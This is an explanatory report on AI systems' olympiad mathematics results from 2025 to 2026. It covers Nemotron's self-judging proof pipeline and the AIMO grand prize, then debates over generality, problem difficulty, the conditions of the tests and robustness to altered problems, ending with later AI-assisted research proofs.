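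The system relied heavily on judging its own work. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, wrote 384 attempts at each problem. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it the top score. If none passed, the models used the criticisms to revise the best candidates and tried again, for up to eight rounds. Finally, all three versions graded the surviving proofs on the IMO's 0-to-7 scale to decide which to submit. The team had trained one version on about 415,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, and more than half of these involved checking proofs.

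This still left errors that the models could not detect. By the end of the contest, the system estimated its score at about 32, and a separate panel of AI judges later gave the same figure. Both estimates were too high on problems 3 and 6. The team let the search continue after the deadline, and after more than eight hours it found a better solution to problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. Those points are unofficial and do not count towards the 30.

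Nemotron's whole run took about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems, or 800 per problem, on chips more powerful than the H100, while an AIMO3 entry had a tenth of a GPU-hour per problem. Moshkov and colleagues released the two specially trained models with their training data and code, so others can in principle repeat the run, but few could afford to. Nemotron's result is the best evidence that open-weight models can write gold-standard proofs, but it is weak evidence of what they can do on one processor in six minutes.

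Private tests on the same problems suggest the cost could be far lower. The software company Cline ran eight models and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored 30, for 12 cents, about 140 times less than Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 cost. Kimi K3's full marks in the solving and revising workflow mentioned earlier were also a research result, not an official IMO score. A one-point margin is weak evidence without grading by the IMO's own graders, especially since two panels of AI judges had overrated Nemotron by two points.

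Other companies reported even higher scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credited the Chinese company RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI, and *Математичний тріумф машин* (24 Канал, 2026) credited Huawei with a perfect score too.

### The grand prize

The AIMO has not announced a winner of the $5 million grand prize, which appears to be unclaimed as of December 2026. AIMO3 could not have decided it, because its entries gave numerical answers and the grand prize requires solutions that experts can mark. Nakago calls 47 out of 50 a "grand prize level score", but 47 was the threshold for AIMO3's largest award, not for the grand prize.

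Nemotron comes much closer to qualifying than the closed systems of 2025 did. It read the same problems as the students and wrote proofs that official graders placed at gold level, and NVIDIA published the models. The AIMO's sharing protocol might require more, but the clearer obstacle is that the score came from the IMO, which the AIMO is not known to have approved as a qualifying competition. Waiving that rule would at least get XTX a publicly shared model this time, but it would still be unfair to teams that had planned around the rules. The AIMO could avoid the dispute by approving a contest that has experts mark the proofs, accepts any publicly shared model, and provides enough computing power to run one like Nemotron.

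## What the olympiad results show about AI reasoning

The gold scores of July 2025 established that a language model could write correct proofs for five olympiad problems. Whether they showed more depended on how general the models were, how hard the problems were, how much help and how many attempts each proof took, and whether a model that solves a problem can also solve an altered version of it. People were arguing over most of these questions within days, and events in 2026 have answered some of them.

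### Were the models general-purpose?

OpenAI made the bolder claim. In a post included in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Alexander Wei said the company had reached gold "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and by letting the model compute for longer. Noam Brown said the model was not IMO-specific, but also that OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data in the preceding months. The method may therefore have been general while the training leaned heavily towards mathematics.

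DeepMind was more open about giving its model extra theorem-proving data, sample solutions and hints. But Luong and Lockhart do not say how many solutions there were, what the hints were, or how much either helped. They thank 50 experts for providing data and evaluations, which suggests that the preparation involved more than a few hints. Students, however, also spend years preparing for the IMO by working through past problems.

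The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that neither company had disclosed enough for anyone to judge. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (Marcus, 2025), they called the scores "awfully impressive" but noted that nobody had explained why these systems did so much better than earlier ones. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to assume that the techniques would work on other kinds of problem. OpenAI's model also wrote in an odd, scratchy style, and on the second problem, in geometry, it wrote more than 300 lines of algebra where DeepMind's gave a classical argument. Marcus and Davis took this as a sign that the system was not a standard language model and might be less versatile than one. That inference is weak, because training that rewards correct proofs regardless of readability could produce the same style in an ordinary model.

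Later results favour the companies. In September, Breuer (2025) reported in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a version of Deep Think had also solved a programming problem that no university team could. By February 2026, experts were directing its work on research problems in mathematics, physics and computer science, according to Luong and Mirrokni (2026). Both reports come from Google, describe updated versions of the system and cover only technical subjects. They make it likely that the approach was general within those subjects, but they don't answer Marcus and Davis's question of why the July system did so well.

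### How hard were the problems?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) raises a different objection, that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve and the sixth was far harder. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who counts a problem rated 40 as hard and one rated 50 as "brutal". An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the six were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only one other time since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50.

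The table shows Chen's ratings alongside the scores of two publicly available models. Expert judges gave these scores, out of 7, for *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025).

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | OpenAI and DeepMind systems | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
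| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 7 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 7 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Problem 3 had the highest rating of those the systems solved. It concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. The solver must find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for all such f and all n. Trying simple values reveals a surprising amount about f. For example, if a and b both equal n, then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). Since f(n) also divides the second term, it must divide n^n.

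The next step is to try prime numbers, which shows that either f(n) = n for every n or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Since f(r) = 1, setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides r^n − 1. Then r also divides r^n − 1, which is impossible because r divides r^n. Every value of f in this case is therefore a power of 2, and a little more work gives c = 4. Epoch AI found that the systems followed much the same path as a human solver, and that the solution required only taking obvious steps carefully.

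Problem 6, the tiling problem, has no such path. The obvious approach is to leave the diagonal of the 2025 by 2025 grid uncovered and fill each row with strips on either side, which takes 4,048 tiles. On a 4 by 4 grid, this approach takes six tiles, but leaving the squares in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of successive rows uncovered takes only five, with a 2 by 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around it. Extending this idea to the full grid reduces the total to 2,112, and the solver must then prove that no arrangement uses fewer. According to TBPN Digest, 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on this problem and six solved it completely.

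Epoch AI could also point to earlier AI results. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem from the US national olympiad rated 30 for difficulty, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's formal system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new systems had caught up with AlphaProof.

Chen rates how hard problems are for people, which weakens this argument. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but GPT-5 averaged 2.3 points on it, and none of the six public models that Balunovic and colleagues tested averaged more than 0.3 on Problem 2. Even the gold-level systems needed paragraphs of algebra for a step in Problem 1 that Chen covers in a sentence, which Epoch AI attributed to poor spatial intuition. Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) had itself warned that people and AI systems find different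 problems hard, and had given only a 5 percent chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. Problem 3 was unusually easy for its place in the contest, so it was reasonable to discount the systems' success on it, but the claim that they showed no new ability seems too strong.

Epoch AI credited the AI systems with better reliability. Each system could submit only one solution per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Wei said that OpenAI's model recognised that it had no correct solution to Problem 6.

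### How much do the conditions matter?

Terence Tao argued in July 2025 that AI capability is not "a singular quantity", because it can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what resources and help a system gets and how people report the results. He imagined changing the conditions for a team of six students at the olympiad. The students might get extra time, use textbooks or the internet, or work together. Their leader might rewrite the problems in an easier form, steer them towards promising approaches, pick the best of several attempts, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if it found no good solution. Under some of these conditions, he wrote, students who might not always manage bronze could reliably win gold.

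Some of this clearly did not apply, since both systems worked from the official problems within the official time, and OpenAI's used no tools. But DeepMind's system explored several approaches at once, rather like a team, and it had hints. The time limit also constrains a computer less than a student. Tao compared extra computing power to a machine that gives students months of thinking time while four and a half hours pass outside. Neither company had disclosed how much compute it used.

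The test by Balunovic and colleagues suggests that letting a model choose among its own attempts could triple its score or more. Each of six models wrote 32 proofs per problem and compared them in a knockout tournament to choose one to submit. The researchers repeated this four times, and two judges marked each chosen proof without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5 averaged 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3, when bronze required 19. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its score is slightly less trustworthy. One judge read some of the unselected proofs and gave a rough estimate that the models would have scored below 10 percent, or about 4 points, without the tournament.

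The way people organise a model's work can matter as much as the number of attempts it gets. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a problem about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof. GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes when it ran inside Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it. Liu and his colleagues built the systems described, and the examples are selected, so the examples show that the setup can make this difference but not how often it does.

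In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Tao's points but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. He argued that nearly all high school students would still score close to zero with most of the advantages on Tao's list. He is right that Tao's caution does not make the proofs any less correct, but it does undermine claims that a system is better than a particular student or a rival's model, which is how many people read the medals.

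### Can a model solve an altered version?

A model can also get a right answer because its training data included a similar problem. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American final-answer contest, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Most models did 10 to 20 percent better on the older paper than expected, and QwQ-32B-Preview did nearly 60 percent better. But the same model had apparently also raised the top score in AIMO2, which used unpublished problems, so it did not rely only on memorized ones. Even new problems are not a complete safeguard, since the researchers found problems very similar to eight of the 30 from the 2025 AIME already online.

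In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge of 2026, the Fields Model Initiative asks entrants to write a program that examines a model that has solved a problem and predicts whether the model will also solve altered versions of that problem. The program can use the model's internal activity as well as its output. Most of the organisers are academic researchers, and Simon Frieder is an adviser.

One of the problems, from the AIMO2 samples, concerns a triangle ABC. The line that bisects angle B meets side AC at X, and a circle passes through A, B and X. Y is another point on that circle, the same distance from C as X, and the line XY meets BC at E. The solver must write the length BE as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator to the denominator. The organisers have turned the side lengths into variables and written code to calculate the answer, so they can generate as many versions as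 they like.

Suppose BC = 12, CA = 14 and AB = 4. The bisector divides AC in proportion to the sides next to it, so CX = 12 × 14/(12 + 4) = 10.5. The circle meets line BC at B and at a second point, B′. For any line through C that crosses the circle twice, the distances from C to the two crossings have the same product, so CB × CB′ = CX × CA = 147, and CB′ = 12.25.

X and Y also lie on a second circle, with centre C and radius 10.5. From any point on the line XY, the product of the signed distances to the two crossings is the same for both circles. If E is a distance x from C, this gives (x − 12)(x − 12.25) = x² − 10.5². The squares cancel, leaving 24.25x = 257.25, so x is about 10.61 and BE = 12 − x = 135/97. The answer is 135 + 97 = 232. A model that can apply this method can solve the problem for any side lengths, unlike one that has only memorized the published answer.

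However, the organisers' code is flawed because it is limited to denominators below 1,000 when it converts BE to a fraction. A triangle with BC = 12, CA = 13 and AB = 3 meets the template's stated conditions and gives BE = 2688/1745. The correct answer is therefore 4433, but the code would return a smaller number. Unless the organisers screen out such cases, an error in the answer key could make a model look fragile.

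The organisers also alter problems without changing the numbers. They reword problems, rename variables, add typing errors or irrelevant facts, or remove a condition so that no answer exists. GPT-5.2 solved the original triangle problem every time but a reworded version only 60 percent of the time. Typing errors in another problem cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60 to 30 percent. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100 to 10 percent on a problem that experts had made unsolvable.

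These drops are selected examples, not averages. The percentages are round, so each probably comes from about ten attempts. If so, a drop from six correct answers to three, or a larger one, would happen by chance almost one time in five even if the typing errors had no effect. Qwen3.5's drop is much too large to be explained by chance, though recognising that a problem has no answer is a somewhat different skill from solving one.

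Predicting these failures is difficult. The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The first used the model's internal state at the end of the problem statement and was right up to 58 percent of the time. The second used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned and reached 69 percent. The margins of error are wide, at 7.5 and 10 points, so the first method may be barely better than guessing. A program could also beat chance by learning which models tend to be fragile, without learning anything about how they reason. Entries were due by 25 October, with a workshop planned for 11 December, and the organisers do not appear to have published results by early December.

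### How the 2025 arguments have aged

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. In July 2025, Marcus and Davis called this "pure fantasy." By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, in 1996. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

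It arrived 16 months later. Liu's history of the period begins in January 2026, when AI solved minor problems posed by Paul Erdős, though some of the answers were already in the literature. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a much more important Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. The counterexample sends different points to the same place, so anyone can check it by calculation. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

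On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as a library of roughly 17 million lines of code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which Gerko helps fund, endorsed it the next day.

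These results show that AI can help produce important new mathematics. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. The Riemann hypothesis also doesn't look like a problem chosen afterwards because AI happened to be good at it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who pointed out that people had been naming it as a test for decades. Marcus and Davis were badly wrong about the pace of progress. Litt's position is easier to defend, because he was warning against reading too much into the IMO scores and allowed that AI might soon overcome the obstacles to research. Epoch AI's argument is defensible for a similar reason, since the 2025 contest could be a poor measure of progress even though progress was very fast.

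The proofs are weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The OpenAI model's disproof in May is better evidence of independent work.

The olympiad results are also weak evidence of reliability, because a proof checker lets people discard any number of failed attempts. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems that its model had attempted. About half were unverified, and Liu reports that within days the company had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu also describes, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Publishing the number of attempted problems partly addresses Tao's worry about silent withdrawals.

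How the models find their answers is still unclear. Tao later suggested the term "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve hard problems by partly improvised means, which may include chance, raw computing power or material from the training data. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes artificial general cleverness as a more honest label* reports his view that such methods can succeed at many tasks, especially when strict tests filter out the errors. That description fits both the Riemann proof and the olympiad proofs. Lean can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it, but it can't show how Claude came up with its suggestion or whether it would do so again.
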